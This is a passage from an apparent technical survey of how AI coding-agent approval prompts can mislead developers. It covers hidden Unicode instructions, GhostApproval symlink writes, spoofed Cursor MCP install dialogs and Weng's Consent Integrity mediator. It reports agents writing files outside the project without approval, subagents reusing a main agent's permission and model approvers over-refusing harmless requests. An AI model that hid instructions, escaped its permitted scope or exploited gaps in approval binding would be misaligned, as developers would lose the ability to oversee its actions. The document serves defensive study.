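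How often the models followed hidden instructions also depended on the encoding. With the tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tag characters. GPT-5.2, under the same conditions, followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70% of the instructions in zero-width characters. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

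A coding agent can normally run code, so Graves's results with the tool are the closer match. The hint is harder to supply secretly. An attacker who controls a tool's description could explain the encoding there in ordinary letters, but a careful user might wonder why a code formatter needs that explanation. Rashidi's eight out of eight is therefore a count of deliveries, not a success rate, as the paper acknowledges.

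Variation selectors need watching as well as tag characters. Graves cites work by Gao and colleagues, who used them to bypass models' safety training without visibly changing the text. A filter or display that covers only Unicode's "format" category would miss variation selectors.

### Removing, refusing or displaying the characters

Removing invisible characters from a command has the same drawbacks as removing escape sequences, and refusing the command is again safer. But refusal blocks more legitimate commands here than it does with escape sequences, because some languages need invisible characters in file names. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside many ordinary words, and several Indic scripts use joiners to control how letters combine. The emoji of a woman at a laptop consists of a woman, a zero-width joiner and a laptop, and removing the joiner leaves two separate pictures.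 Graves warns against stripping all zero-width characters for this reason and recommends filters aimed at the patterns that hidden messages use. Such a filter would leave Persian text and emoji intact, but it would do little to protect commands, because a single zero-width space can make a command name a different file without forming a pattern.

OpenClaw displays each invisible character as a code, which preserves the information and lets the operator decide. This works well for commands made up almost entirely of basic Latin letters, digits and symbols. For an operator who works with Persian file names, the codes would interrupt ordinary words and might appear so often that a suspicious one no longer stood out. The flag of Scotland emoji would become a black flag followed by six codes totaling 54 characters.

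Codes also take up space. A run of 200 tag characters would become 1,800 visible characters, which would fill 18 rows of a terminal 100 columns wide and could push the rest of the command out of view, though the operator would have an obvious reason to refuse. A client could replace a long run with a count, such as "200 invisible characters", and show the codes on request. It could also mark a joiner between an `e` and a full stop but not between two emoji or two Persian letters, but this would need reliable rules for every script.

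Tool descriptions are easier to fix than commands because they don't have to run exactly as written. Rashidi recommends that the client either show a placeholder for each character it can't draw or refuse the description until someone has cleaned it. A client could also remove the hidden characters when the description arrives and give the same cleaned text to the user and the model. That would protect both, but the user wouldn't learn that the server had sent hidden text. Refusing the server is more informative when the description contains a long run of tag characters, since the three flag emoji that use them need only six each.

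## GhostApproval and Cursor's install dialog: names shown in place of what they refer to

A prompt can show a file name correctly and still mislead the developer, because the name may lead to a different file. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on July 8, 2026, describes this fault and some related ones in six coding agents. Cursor's dialog for installing MCP servers had a comparable fault in 2025. It could display the name of a well-known tool while launching an attacker's command.

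### How a symbolic link redirects an edit

A symbolic link has no contents of its own apart from the path of its target, the file or folder to which it redirects reads and writes. Suppose a developer called Ana has a link named `summary.txt` in her project folder:

```
/home/ana/project/summary.txt  ->  /home/ana/diary.txt
```

When a program adds a line to `summary.txt`, the operating system follows the link and puts the line in the diary, even if the program doesn't check for links. A coding agent might propose this edit, and its client might then show Ana a prompt to approve a change to `summary.txt`. The prompt shows the same filename as the model's tool call, but if she approves it, the edit changes her diary.

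Many projects contain symbolic links, which developers use for tasks such as sharing one settings file between several folders. Git, the program most developers use to copy projects and track changes, stores links along with the other files, so a project copied from a stranger can contain links the stranger made. A link can point outside the project, and its target doesn't have to exist yet.

A client that tries to keep edits inside the project can't simply check how a path begins. The path `/home/ana/project/summary.txt` begins with `/home/ana/project/`, so it would pass. The client has to resolve the path first, which means following every link until it reaches the real location, or canonical path. It has to do this for each folder in the path as well as for the file, because a link can stand for a whole folder:

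| Path in the tool call | Which part is a link | Canonical path | Inside the project? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `summary.txt` | The file | `/home/ana/diary.txt` | No |
| `letters/June.txt` | The folder `letters` | `/home/ana/private/June.txt` | No |
| `latest.txt` | The file | `/home/ana/project/July.txt` | Yes |

The earlier cases mostly concerned shell commands, but these concern edits, which a client can make without starting a shell. They are still display mismatches, because Ana approves one edit and the client makes another.

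An edit can also cause a command to run, because many shells run a start-up file whenever a terminal opens. A line added to that file will run later without an approval prompt. Another file lists the keys that allow remote login to the machine over SSH. Wiz used both kinds of file in its tests.

Links can also mislead people who approve shell commands. *SymJack-hijack, Exa MCP*, a thread in Cursor's user forum, quotes research in which a developer approved what looked like an ordinary file copy, and the copy added malicious settings for the agent. OpenClaw's fix, which ties an approval to the exact argument list, wouldn't catch this, because the list for a copy to `summary.txt` is the same whether `summary.txt` is a normal file or a link to the diary.

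### Wiz's tests of six coding agents

Wiz's research began on February 10, 2026, when a researcher tried a symbolic link in a coding tool and the agent wrote through it to a file outside the project. The company then built a project containing a link disguised as a settings file and a README that specified what the agent should add to it. In Wiz's scenario, a developer downloads the project and asks the agent to set it up. Wiz reported its findings to the six vendors between February 12 and March 5.

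Amazon Q Developer is Amazon's coding assistant, Google Antigravity is a code editor with an agent, and Augment and Windsurf are coding assistants from smaller companies. The table shows the products' status as of July 2026.

| Tool | What the developer saw | When the agent wrote | CVE | Fixed version | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the edit | Before approval | CVE-2026-12958 | Language server 1.69.0 | Fixed |
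| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After approval | None listed | Disputed, see below | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn about links |
| Augment | No prompt | Without approval | None listed | None | No fix released |
| Cursor | The proposed edit under the link's name | After approval, according to Wiz | CVE-2026-50549 | 3.0 | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt with the link's name | After approval | Google was considering one | Released May 22; number unclear | Fixed |
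| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons after the edit | Before approval | None listed | None | No fix released |

SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* and Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* report the same vendor statuses. Wiz sent a report to Cognition, which makes Windsurf, on March 2, and Cognition acknowledged it on June 23. Augment acknowledged the report it received from Wiz in February and promised an update, but hadn't sent one when Wiz published.

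For Antigravity, Wiz lists version 1.19.6, but that may be the version it tested and not the one with the fix, so the release date is a safer guide. Amazon's fix is in the language server, a background program that comes with the Amazon Q plugins and normally updates itself. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, lists the first plugin versions that include the fix: 2.20 for Visual Studio Code, 4.3 for JetBrains editors, 2.7.4 for Eclipse and 1.94.0.0 for Visual Studio. The bulletin offers no workaround for people who can't upgrade. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) scores the flaw 8.5 out of 10.

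None of these sources describes an attack outside research. Wiz doesn't report how often each agent followed the README, so its tests show that the fault existed in each product but not how reliably an attacker could use it. Wiz sells a product that detects such attacks, and SecurityWeek reports that Google, one of the six vendors, owns Wiz. But AWS and Cursor confirmed the problem and released fixes, which supports Wiz's findings.

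### Misleading prompts and late prompts

Wiz calls all six findings GhostApproval, but only Claude Code, Antigravity and, according to Wiz, Cursor showed the developer a misleading name before writing to the file. In these three products, the developer could have refused the edit if the prompt had shown where it would be written.

Wiz emphasizes Claude Code most because the model had identified the real file. In its reasoning, the model described the supposed settings file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the prompt showed only the link's name. Wiz's evidence is slightly untidy, since it attributes another remark, about a configuration file for the zsh shell, to both Claude Code and Augment in identical words. But the prompt is at fault whether or not the model noticed the link. The client can get the canonical path from the operating system, which is more reliable than depending on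 the model to mention it, especially when the model may be following an attacker's instructions.

Amazon Q and Windsurf made the edit before offering the developer a choice. A more accurate name would have helped the developer understand what had happened, but it couldn't have prevented the edit. Windsurf's "Accept" and "Reject" labels made this worse because the edit looked pending when the agent had already saved it.

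Writing an edit to disk before asking for approval can be reasonable when the file is ordinary source code. The developer can run the program with the edit before deciding whether to keep it, and Git can restore the old version. A file outside the project may not be tracked in Git, and a change to it may take effect at once. If the agent adds a stranger's key to the list of keys accepted for login, the stranger can log in and copy data before the developer presses Reject, and removing the key afterwards won't undo that.

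In its bulletin, AWS describes the fault in Amazon Q only as a missing check on symbolic links and doesn't mention whether the agent now asks before it writes. Amazon Q may therefore still save edits inside the project first and offer to undo them later. That would be much less dangerous once the agent could no longer write outside the project, although some files inside a project also contain commands that run automatically.

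Augment's flaw was showing no approval prompt, rather than a misleading one. It also followed links when reading files. Wiz tested this by putting a file of fake credentials outside the project, linking to it from inside, and asking the agent whether the project contained any keys. The agent found the file and displayed its contents in the chat. Many clients let an agent read project files without approval, so they need to resolve paths before reads as well as writes. Anthropic had fixed a link-following flaw in Claude Code 2.1.7. GitLab rates that flaw 7.5 out of 10, based entirely on the loss of confidential data.

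### Two accounts of the fault in Cursor

According to Wiz, Cursor displayed the proposed edit under the link's name and wrote to the link's target when the developer clicked Accept. Wiz identifies this fault as CVE-2026-50549, but the CVE Program's entry under that number, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), describes something different. According to the entry, Cursor tried to resolve each path before writing, but if that failed, it used the unresolved path and wrote without asking.

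Suppose the link `summary.txt` points to `/home/ana/July.txt`, which doesn't exist yet. Cursor tries to resolve the link to its canonical path and gets an error. It uses the link's own path instead, `/home/ana/project/summary.txt`, which appears to be inside the project, and saves the edit there. The operating system follows the link and creates `July.txt` outside the project. The same could happen if the target existed but Cursor lacked permission to read the path.

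The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) matches the official entry in reporting that no approval was involved, and credits the discovery to another company, Cato AI Labs. The two accounts may describe two effects of the same weakness, since in both Cursor followed links without showing where they led. Cursor may also have used one number for separate reports. If the official entry covers everything that went wrong, Cursor belongs with the agents that wrote without permission, and its prompt was not the main problem.

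The sources also differ on dates. Wiz dates Cursor's fix to June 5, but The Hacker News dates version 3.0 to April 2. The CVE Program reserved the CVE number on June 4 and published the entry on June 25, so Wiz's date may refer to the advisory rather than the software. All three sources give 3.0 as the first safe version. The CVE entry lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and includes an assessment from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists no known exploitation.

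### The disagreement between Wiz and Anthropic

Wiz reported the Claude Code prompt to Anthropic on February 14, and Anthropic closed the report the next day. It said the scenario "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when they first started Claude Code there, and had then explicitly approved the edit. Anthropic had responded to Checkmarx's report on padded prompts in much the same way.

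Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If the prompt names a settings file but the agent writes to the list of login keys, Wiz considers the user's consent "formally present but substantively empty". Wiz doesn't claim to have settled whether a tool should protect people from deceptive projects, but notes that AWS, Google and Cursor all treated the fault as a vulnerability.

The argument from trust is partly right. A developer who trusts a project will often run its programs, which can write anywhere the developer can, so a malicious link gives the project little extra power. But a developer may ask an agent to look through or set up a project before running anything in it, and trusting a folder is a poor guide to what someone would allow outside it. Ana could trust her project completely and still object to an edit in her diary.

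AWS draws the boundary around the workspace, the folder the developer has opened. Its bulletin describes the danger as a link that leads outside the "workspace trust boundary". The bulletin also covers CVE-2026-12957, a flaw in which Amazon Q could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files. AWS registered this as a vulnerability even though the attack worked only if the user had agreed to trust the workspace.

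Anthropic's other argument, that the user approved the edit, is weaker here than it was against Checkmarx. A developer could scroll up to read a padded command, but scrolling won't show Ana where a link points. To be safe, she would have to open another terminal and list the folder's contents before every edit.

Anthropic has accepted reports about links in cases where no approval prompt appeared. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-39861* describes a flaw in which a command inside Claude Code's sandbox could create a link to a location outside the project, but couldn't write through it. Claude Code itself, which runs outside the sandbox, later followed the link and wrote to the target without prompting the user. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64, and GCVE's *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP* (2026) dates the advisory to April 21.

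The two decisions suggest that Anthropic treats a missing prompt as a vulnerability but leaves a prompt with a misleading file name to the user's judgement. That distinction is easy to apply, but it relies most on users' judgement when they have the least information, because a misleading prompt falsely assures them about the file and a missing prompt doesn't.

### When Claude Code began to warn about links

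Anthropic now includes a warning about links in the prompt, but it and Wiz disagree about when the warning appeared. Wiz initially said that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn users before writing to sensitive files, and that Anthropic had declined to say whether Wiz's report prompted the change. On July 7, Anthropic told Wiz that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report, as a result of an internal review. It added that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply.

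This conflicts with Wiz's record. Wiz lists Claude Code version 2.1.42, which is later than 2.1.32 and should have had the warning. Its first test of any coding tool was also five days after the date Anthropic gives. Yet the prompt Wiz describes asked only about an edit to the settings file.

Both companies could be right if the early warning covered only some targets or some kinds of link. A release after 2.1.32 may also have broken the warning, or Wiz may have recorded the wrong version. Anthropic didn't mention a warning in its February reply, as Wiz quotes it, although that would have been an easy way to answer the report. The person who handled the report may not have known about the nine-day-old change. SecurityWeek repeats Anthropic's statement that the protection came first, but doesn't report any test of it.

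The order affects how much credit Anthropic deserves, but makes little difference to a user choosing a version. Version 2.1.173 is the earliest that Wiz says has the warning. It also includes the sandbox fix from 2.1.64, which matters because a warning inside a prompt can't help when the agent writes without showing a prompt.

### Names and commands in Cursor's install dialog

A file name leads to its target through the file system, so a client can look up where it goes. The name of an MCP server has no such connection to the command that starts the server. Whoever offers the server writes both:

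```
Name:     Calendar helper
Command:  wc -l "June notes.txt"
```

In this example, the computer will count lines whatever the name is, which has nothing to do with a calendar. The name is no more reliable than the description a model writes beside a command.

Cursor lets people install an MCP server through a deep link, which opens an application and passes it a request. The link contains the server's name and a configuration that includes the command. The security company Proofpoint reports that the browser first asks whether to open Cursor, which then shows an installation dialog. Proofpoint found no way to install a server in default configurations without the user clicking and accepting. The dialog is therefore an approval prompt, although a web page or message can trigger it without any language model.

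The CVE Program's *Cursor* (2025) confirms a serious fault in this dialog, numbered CVE-2025-64106. A specially written link could bypass the usual warning and hide the command from a user who accepted the server. Riley's *Critical Flaw in Cursor MCP Installation* (2025) describes how the security company Cyata used this fault to produce a dialog that appeared to install Playwright, a popular tool for controlling web browsers. When the user agreed, Cursor instead ran commands that Cyata had chosen. The dialog gave the user a familiar name as a reason to agree and left out the information that could have contradicted it.

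According to Riley, Cursor released a fix within two days of the discovery. He attributes the fault to weak validation of the links but doesn't explain what the fix changed. The CVE Program published its entry on November 4, 2025, with a score of 8.8 out of 10. The entry's description covers versions up to 1.7.28, but its version data covers everything before 2.0, so 2.0 is the safer minimum. An assessment added the next day lists no known exploitation.

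*The Cursor deeplink vulnerability*, published on July 15, 2026 by Adversa AI, another security company, describes another fault in the dialog. An earlier version showed the program but not its arguments, so a command to run `wc` on a file would appear only as `wc`. Cursor fixed that fault, CVE-2025-54133, by adding the arguments to the dialog. But it put them in a single-line text box, so blank space could push the end of a long command out of view.

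Adversa AI first saw this in version 3.4.20 and found it still present in version 3.9.8 on the day of publication. Cursor had closed Adversa AI's report as a duplicate of one from April 27 and named the single-line box as the cause. Adversa AI also found that a link that looked like a request to review a colleague's code could open the install dialog, so the developer might already misunderstand what they were approving. It suggests wrapping the arguments over several lines or adding a control that reveals the full command. Either change would fix the padding problem, but the developer would still have to notice that the command didn't match the name.

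### Resolving the name before asking

Wiz recommends that clients resolve links before showing a prompt, warn clearly when the real path is outside the project, and never write before the user has agreed. For Ana's file, the steps would be:

1. The client resolves `summary.txt` and gets `/home/ana/diary.txt`.
2. It shows both paths and marks the second as outside the project.
3. It waits for Ana's answer and leaves the disk unchanged until then.
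4. If she agrees, it writes to the canonical path that it displayed.

The client has to stop if the first step fails, or it will repeat the fault described in Cursor's CVE entry. A file that doesn't exist yet has no canonical path, so the client can resolve the folder that will contain the file and add the new name to the result. Before doing so, it has to check whether a link already has that name, since a link to a missing file can look like a new file.

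Ana needs to see both paths. If the prompt showed only `/home/ana/diary.txt`, she might not understand why an agent working on her project had proposed it. With the two side by side, she can see that a link connects them and decide whether she expected that:

```
Edit:      summary.txt
Writes to: /home/ana/diary.txt (outside the project)
```

The last step matters because a link can change while the prompt is on the screen. If the client followed `summary.txt` a second time, it might reach a file that Ana was never shown. Writing to the canonical path prevents that substitution, though someone could still replace a folder in the path with a link. Preventing every change between approval and action requires a stricter check, which Consent Integrity is meant to provide.

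The main drawback is extra warnings. Some developers keep their personal settings in one folder and link to them from many places, so they would see the warning during legitimate work and might learn to ignore it. A client could reduce the number of warnings by not warning about links whose targets are inside the project, such as `latest.txt` in the earlier table. For the few files that control logins or run commands automatically, it could require a separate confirmation or refuse the edit. Wiz argues that a prompt for one of these files should look very different from a prompt for an ordinary settings file.

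This repair works best for edits that the client makes itself. If Ana approves a shell command, the client can resolve the paths in its arguments, but the program may open other files once it starts. A sandbox partly addresses this by limiting where programs can write. The client still has to resolve links even when it has a sandbox. In the Claude Code flaw fixed in 2.1.64, a sandboxed command created a link, and the client, which ran outside the sandbox, followed it.

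An MCP server's name has no path to resolve, so it needs a different fix. The dialog can show the full command and its arguments first and treat the name as an untrusted label. Organisations can also restrict which servers their developers may install. Adversa AI recommends allowing only specific servers from their authentic source and blocking the rest. Such an allowlist has to match the command as well as the name, or an attacker could reuse an allowed name. Check Point Research reported a similar mistake in Cursor's project settings, where an approval stayed attached to a server's name even after someone had changed the command.

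## Consent Integrity: a design that ties the prompt to the action

Most of the fixes described so far close one gap, such as an unresolved link or a missing argument. In June 2026 Weng proposed Consent Integrity, a general requirement meant to rule out every kind of display mismatch. It adapts ideas from digital signatures and from devices for approving payments, where the same problem had already come up.

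### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a number that a program computes from a file's bytes and the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to those exact bytes. But the signer reads what another program displays from the bytes. Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues point out in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that signers never see the bits they sign, only one possible representation of them.

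The same bytes can appear differently on screen. Suppose a spreadsheet formula displays 100 in June and 900 from July onwards. A manager who signs the file in June sees 100. In July the signature is still valid because the formula hasn't changed, but everyone who opens the file sees 900. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) examined attacks of this kind in *Digital Signatures and Electronic Documents*.

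The requirement that signers see exactly what their signature covers is called "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that signing on a general-purpose computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely hard to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. Their method applies directly only to ASCII documents, and anything with richer formatting needs a special language to define its layout. Most shell commands are also ASCII, but ASCII includes the escape byte, so a terminal can still display them incorrectly.

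A hardware wallet receives a proposed payment from the computer, shows it on its own screen, and signs it only after the owner presses a button. A protected chip sends the details straight to the screen, so malware on the computer can't change what the owner reads. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), a study of approval systems for AI agents, describes a related rule in European payment regulation. The code that approves a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

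### The Bybit theft

Around February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The theft shows how much a false display can cost, though it did not involve coding agents.

Bybit kept the money in a shared wallet that needed signatures from at least three people. They reviewed transactions on a website called Safe{Wallet}, and the attackers had altered the site's code through a developer's computer. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct what happened when one of Bybit's signers approved a routine transfer:

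1. The altered code saved a copy of the transfer.
2. It sent a different transaction to the signer's own wallet for signature.
3. Once the wallet had signed, the code put the original transfer back on the website.

The site behaved normally for everyone else. The transaction that Bybit's staff actually signed replaced the program controlling the shared wallet with one belonging to the attackers, who then emptied the wallet.

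Rivas and colleagues infer from the code that the website showed the signers the intended transfer. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last signer, gave the same account. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he also said he hadn't checked the transaction on his hardware wallet before signing.

He might not have caught the false request even if he had checked it on his wallet's screen. It looked slightly different from the real one, but both consisted largely of data that people can't read. The most important difference was a field that changed from 0 to 1, which allowed outside code to alter the shared wallet. Bybit had signed a legitimate transaction with the same setting a month earlier.

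The signatures worked correctly, because the transaction that ran was the one the wallets had signed. The website's display was false, and the trusted display on the wallets was too hard to interpret. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that a separate computer calculate a fingerprint of the intended transaction and that the signer compare it, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. The signer can do this without understanding the transaction data.

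### Weng's four conditions

Weng considers a coding agent harder to supervise than a payment, because the agent also supplies the words in the prompt and because commands are harder to decode than payment details. The second reason is debatable, since the Bybit transaction also needed a good deal of decoding, but commands are certainly no easier.

The proposed remedy is a mediator, a separate program that every consequential action must pass through on its way from the agent to the operating system. Consent Integrity then has four conditions:

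| Condition | What it requires | An earlier case in which it failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful rendering | The mediator builds the prompt from the real action and not from the agent's description | OpenClaw showed a command without its final arguments |
| Faithfulness | The prompt states the facts that matter for security, even if the command disguises them | Claude Code named a link but not the file outside the project |
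| Trusted path | The agent can't draw on the prompt, cover it or answer it | Tool titles in OpenClaw could contain escape sequences |
| Binding | No other action can run under the same approval | OpenClaw accepted an old approval for a different argument list |

The facts that matter include network connections, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible deletion, gaining extra privileges and writing outside the project. If an agent proposed to sort a list of names and save the result over Ana's diary, the prompt might read:

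```
Agent's description (unverified):  Sort the list of names
Command:                           sort names.txt > /home/ana/diary.txt
Warning:                           Writes outside the project
```

The mediator works out the last two lines itself. It keeps the agent's description, but labels it as untrusted.

Kodathala and colleagues tested whether such a label is enough, using a similar prompt and simulated approvers. In 609 replayed attacks, the agent described the user's task while requesting something else. An approver that compared the prompt with the task let through 54% of the attacks when the agent wrote the whole prompt, and 3% when a trusted program built the prompt from the real request. A second approver, which relied on the agent's description whenever it was visible, let through 54% even with the program's prompt, and 5% when the description was removed.

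Those approvers only followed their programming, so the percentages don't predict how people would behave, but they are a reason to leave the agent's description out of the prompt. The same study asked 15 language models to act as approvers, as some agents already do. The models refused 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted prompt. Removing the description from that prompt changed almost nothing. With the trusted prompt, the models also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%.

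### Binding an approval to one action

A prompt can be accurate when the developer reads it but become wrong if the command changes afterward. Binding prevents this with a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a 256-bit fingerprint. Changing a single character produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one.

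The mediator calculates the hash of the action *A* that the developer approved. When the agent asks to run an action *B* under that approval, the mediator calculates its hash too, and runs it only if the two are equal:

```
hash(A) = hash(B)    run B
hash(A) ≠ hash(B)    refuse B
```

The hash has to come from a canonical form of the action, a fixed way of writing it down so that the same action always gives the same bytes. For a shell command, this could be the argument list with the boundaries between arguments marked. A command that counts the lines in `June notes.txt` would then have a different hash from one that looks for two files, `June` and `notes.txt`. If the canonical form drops something that affects execution, as OpenClaw's text dropped a trailing space, two actions that differ only in that detail have the same hash, and the comparison wrongly passes.

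If the canonical form is inconsistent, a checker can make the opposite error and refuse a valid approval. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit binds each approval to a hash of the whole action, and it writes decimal numbers the way Python does. Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would give a different hash in a checker written in another language. Refusing a valid approval is a nuisance, but it is safer than accepting a changed action.

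An attacker may have plenty of time to make a change, because many toolkits for building agents save a paused task and resume it after someone approves. The same study measured binding in eight such toolkits. Three prevented substitution, one partly prevented it and four didn't. In LangGraph and Agno, anyone with access to the saved task could change the arguments before it resumed, and the toolkit ran the new ones. Earlier research had reported this fault in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but the substitution still worked in 3.1.3. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected a resumed task whose arguments had changed. The tests didn't include Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

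A system can also avoid the problem by storing the approved action and running only the stored copy, as OpenClaw now does with its plans.

### Files that a command uses

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. Suppose a developer approves `bash count.sh`, which runs a script that counts notes. The argument list stays the same if someone rewrites `count.sh` after the approval, so a mediator that hashed only the list would run the new script.

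Before asking for approval, Weng's mediator reads the script and searches it for dangerous operations. It also checks files when the agent writes them and stores the result. But the paper defines binding in terms of the action and doesn't specify that the hash includes the script's contents. If the hash leaves them out, another program could edit the script while the prompt is on the screen, and the hashes would still match.

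Adding the script's contents to the hash would solve this for one file, but the script may start a second script, which may load a library or read a settings file. To cover everything, the mediator would have to know in advance every file the command would use.

Symbolic links raise the same difficulty, because a hash of the link's name stays the same when the link's target changes. Kodathala and colleagues' system can resolve links and bind the approval to the real path, provided it runs on the machine that holds the files. In their simulations, attacks that replaced a link after approval always succeeded when the approval wasn't tied to the action, and never when it was.

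*Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026, working draft) measured what a hash can miss in Claude Code 2.1.197. The agent had permission to run exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, which saves a set of changes in Git under the label "wip". The project had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically, which added every changed file to that set. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit to a notes file that the permission hadn't mentioned. The agent was doing an ordinary task, with no injected instructions.

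Wang then designed a token, a hash made with a secret key from seven details of the permission, including the arguments, the session and the agent's identity. In a replay of the recorded runs, the token would have stopped one of the nine commits. In that run the agent had added a harmless second command, so the text no longer matched. The other eight used exactly the approved command, so the token would have allowed them. The token was much better at stopping subagents, helpers that the main agent starts, from using a permission granted to the main agent. Subagents did this in 18 of 19 runs without the token and would have done it in none with it.

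These rates come from a project that Wang set up to produce the fault. Calling the extra file unauthorised depends on Wang's rule about what a permission covers, and a developer who installed the hook might want it to work that way. But the limit on hashing doesn't depend on the rates or that rule, because the command was the same as the approved one and its effect came from a file that the command didn't name.

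### Commands that the analyser can't explain

The analyser is the part of the mediator that works out what a command will do. No analyser can do this for every program, because compiled programs contain machine code that may be very hard to interpret, and scripts can assemble new instructions while they run. A rule that every prompt must state every relevant fact would therefore be impossible to meet.

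Weng therefore weakens the rule. The mediator must state every danger that its analyser can reliably establish, and mark anything it can't classify as uninspectable or high-risk. It must never let a dangerous action through as if it were safe. Weng calls this failure a silent approval bypass and sets a target of zero.

A mediator could meet the target of no silent bypasses by marking every command uninspectable, but developers would then learn nothing from its prompts. The target makes sense only alongside a measure of how often the mediator interrupts ordinary work with unexplained warnings.

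The prototype tries to limit such warnings by tracking where files came from. A script the agent wrote under supervision needs no second check, and the prototype treats a program built on the machine as inspectable. It warns when something runs a file downloaded from the network. The rule about built programs is the weakest, because a build often downloads other people's code.

### Tests on misuse and ordinary use

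Weng tested the prototype, about 500 lines of Python, on two public collections of commands. GTFOBins lists ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs, for example to read protected files or gain extra privileges. The tldr-pages collection gives everyday examples of how to use command-line tools.

| | GTFOBins (misuse) | tldr-pages (ordinary use) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commands tested | 1,330 | 28,798 |
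| Programs covered | 478 | 6,503 |
| Prompt that stated a danger | 405 (30.5%) | About 8.9% |
| Prompt marked uninspectable | 792 (59.5%) | 87.0% |
| No prompt | 133 (10.0%) | 4.1% |

The 8.9% is the difference between the 95.9% of ordinary commands that caused a prompt and the 87.0% marked uninspectable.

The prototype flagged 90% of the misuse, but it prompted even more often in ordinary use, so a prompt alone did not indicate danger. The uninspectable label was also more common on ordinary commands. A stated danger was a better indicator of misuse, where it appeared over three times as often as in ordinary use. The comparison is rough because the collections cover different programs.

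The 133 commands that passed silently varied in seriousness. Of these, 85 wrote to temporary folders, which the prototype didn't count as outside the project. Another 19 wrote files inside the project that could do harm only if a later command used them, and 8 did harmless things such as creating a folder. The remaining 21, or 1.6% of the collection, included text editors and viewers that can start other programs.

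The 10% figure may still make the design look better than it is. An earlier version passed 15.0% of the same collection, and Weng reduced this by adding a check for writes outside the project and broadening two other checks. Neither change was specific to GTFOBins, but a new collection would test the improved version more fairly.

The 95.9% also doesn't measure how often a developer would see a prompt, because the tldr collection gives an obscure program as much weight as a common one. Most developers use a small number of programs over and over, and a mediator that recognised those few would interrupt much less often. Measuring the difference would require a record of real work, which the study didn't include.

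### The list of trusted tools

Both results come largely from the prototype's list of trusted programs. The prototype lets commands that use listed programs through unless it detects a danger, and it normally marks unlisted programs as uninspectable. A missing entry was the only reason for the uninspectable label on 83.4% of the ordinary commands, and all 133 silent passes on GTFOBins used a listed program.

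The search program `find`, with its `-delete` option, shows the difficulty. A mediator with a simple list would behave as follows:

| Command | `find` is on the list | `find` is not on the list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for a file | No prompt | Uninspectable |
| Search and delete | No prompt, if the analyser misses the option | Uninspectable |

If `find` is on the list, the developer avoids a pointless prompt but may lose files without warning. Otherwise, the developer gets the same warning for both commands and has to work out which is dangerous. People who see too many such warnings would also learn to approve them without reading.

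Weng concludes that a mediator that only examines commands before they start can trade one error for the other but can't eliminate both. A rule that recognises `-delete` would fix this example, and similar rules produced the drop from 15.0% to 10.0%. But such rules would have to cover thousands of options across programs, and new versions add more.

A mediator could avoid the trade-off by monitoring a program while it runs, which Weng leaves to future work. It would then detect an attempt to delete a file instead of having to predict it from the command. But the program may have done part of its work by then, so a developer who refused the deletion could be left with a half-changed project.

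### What the prototype leaves out

The paper is a preprint by a single author, who calls it a proof of concept. It reports no tests with real coding agents. Instead, a small program simulated the attacker by describing one action and attempting another.

Weng also wrote test cases for the attacks Checkmarx had described. The prototype let none of the 22 malicious cases through without a prompt, prompted for none of the 10 harmless ones, and refused all 3 attempts to swap an action after approval. Weng wrote both the analyser and the cases, and warns against relying on these results. An earlier version had also scored perfectly on its own test cases but missed common misuse of trusted programs.

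Ten harmless cases are too few to establish a rate of false prompts. A mediator that wrongly prompted for one harmless task in four would still handle all ten correctly about 6% of the time. The tldr results are a much better guide to how often the prototype would interrupt ordinary work.

More seriously, the prototype assumes two parts of the design that nobody had built for it. The first is interception, which stops the agent from bypassing the mediator. If the agent can start a program by another route, no prompt appears and the hashes are never compared. The flaw fixed in Claude Code 2.1.64, where the client followed a link from outside the sandbox, shows how easily such a route can appear. Weng expects operating-system sandboxes to close these routes.

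The second is the trusted path, which Weng considers weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel, such as another device. The prototype's analyser averaged 0.056 milliseconds per command, but that excludes interception and the trusted path, which would account for most of the delay in a finished system.

### Later designs and products

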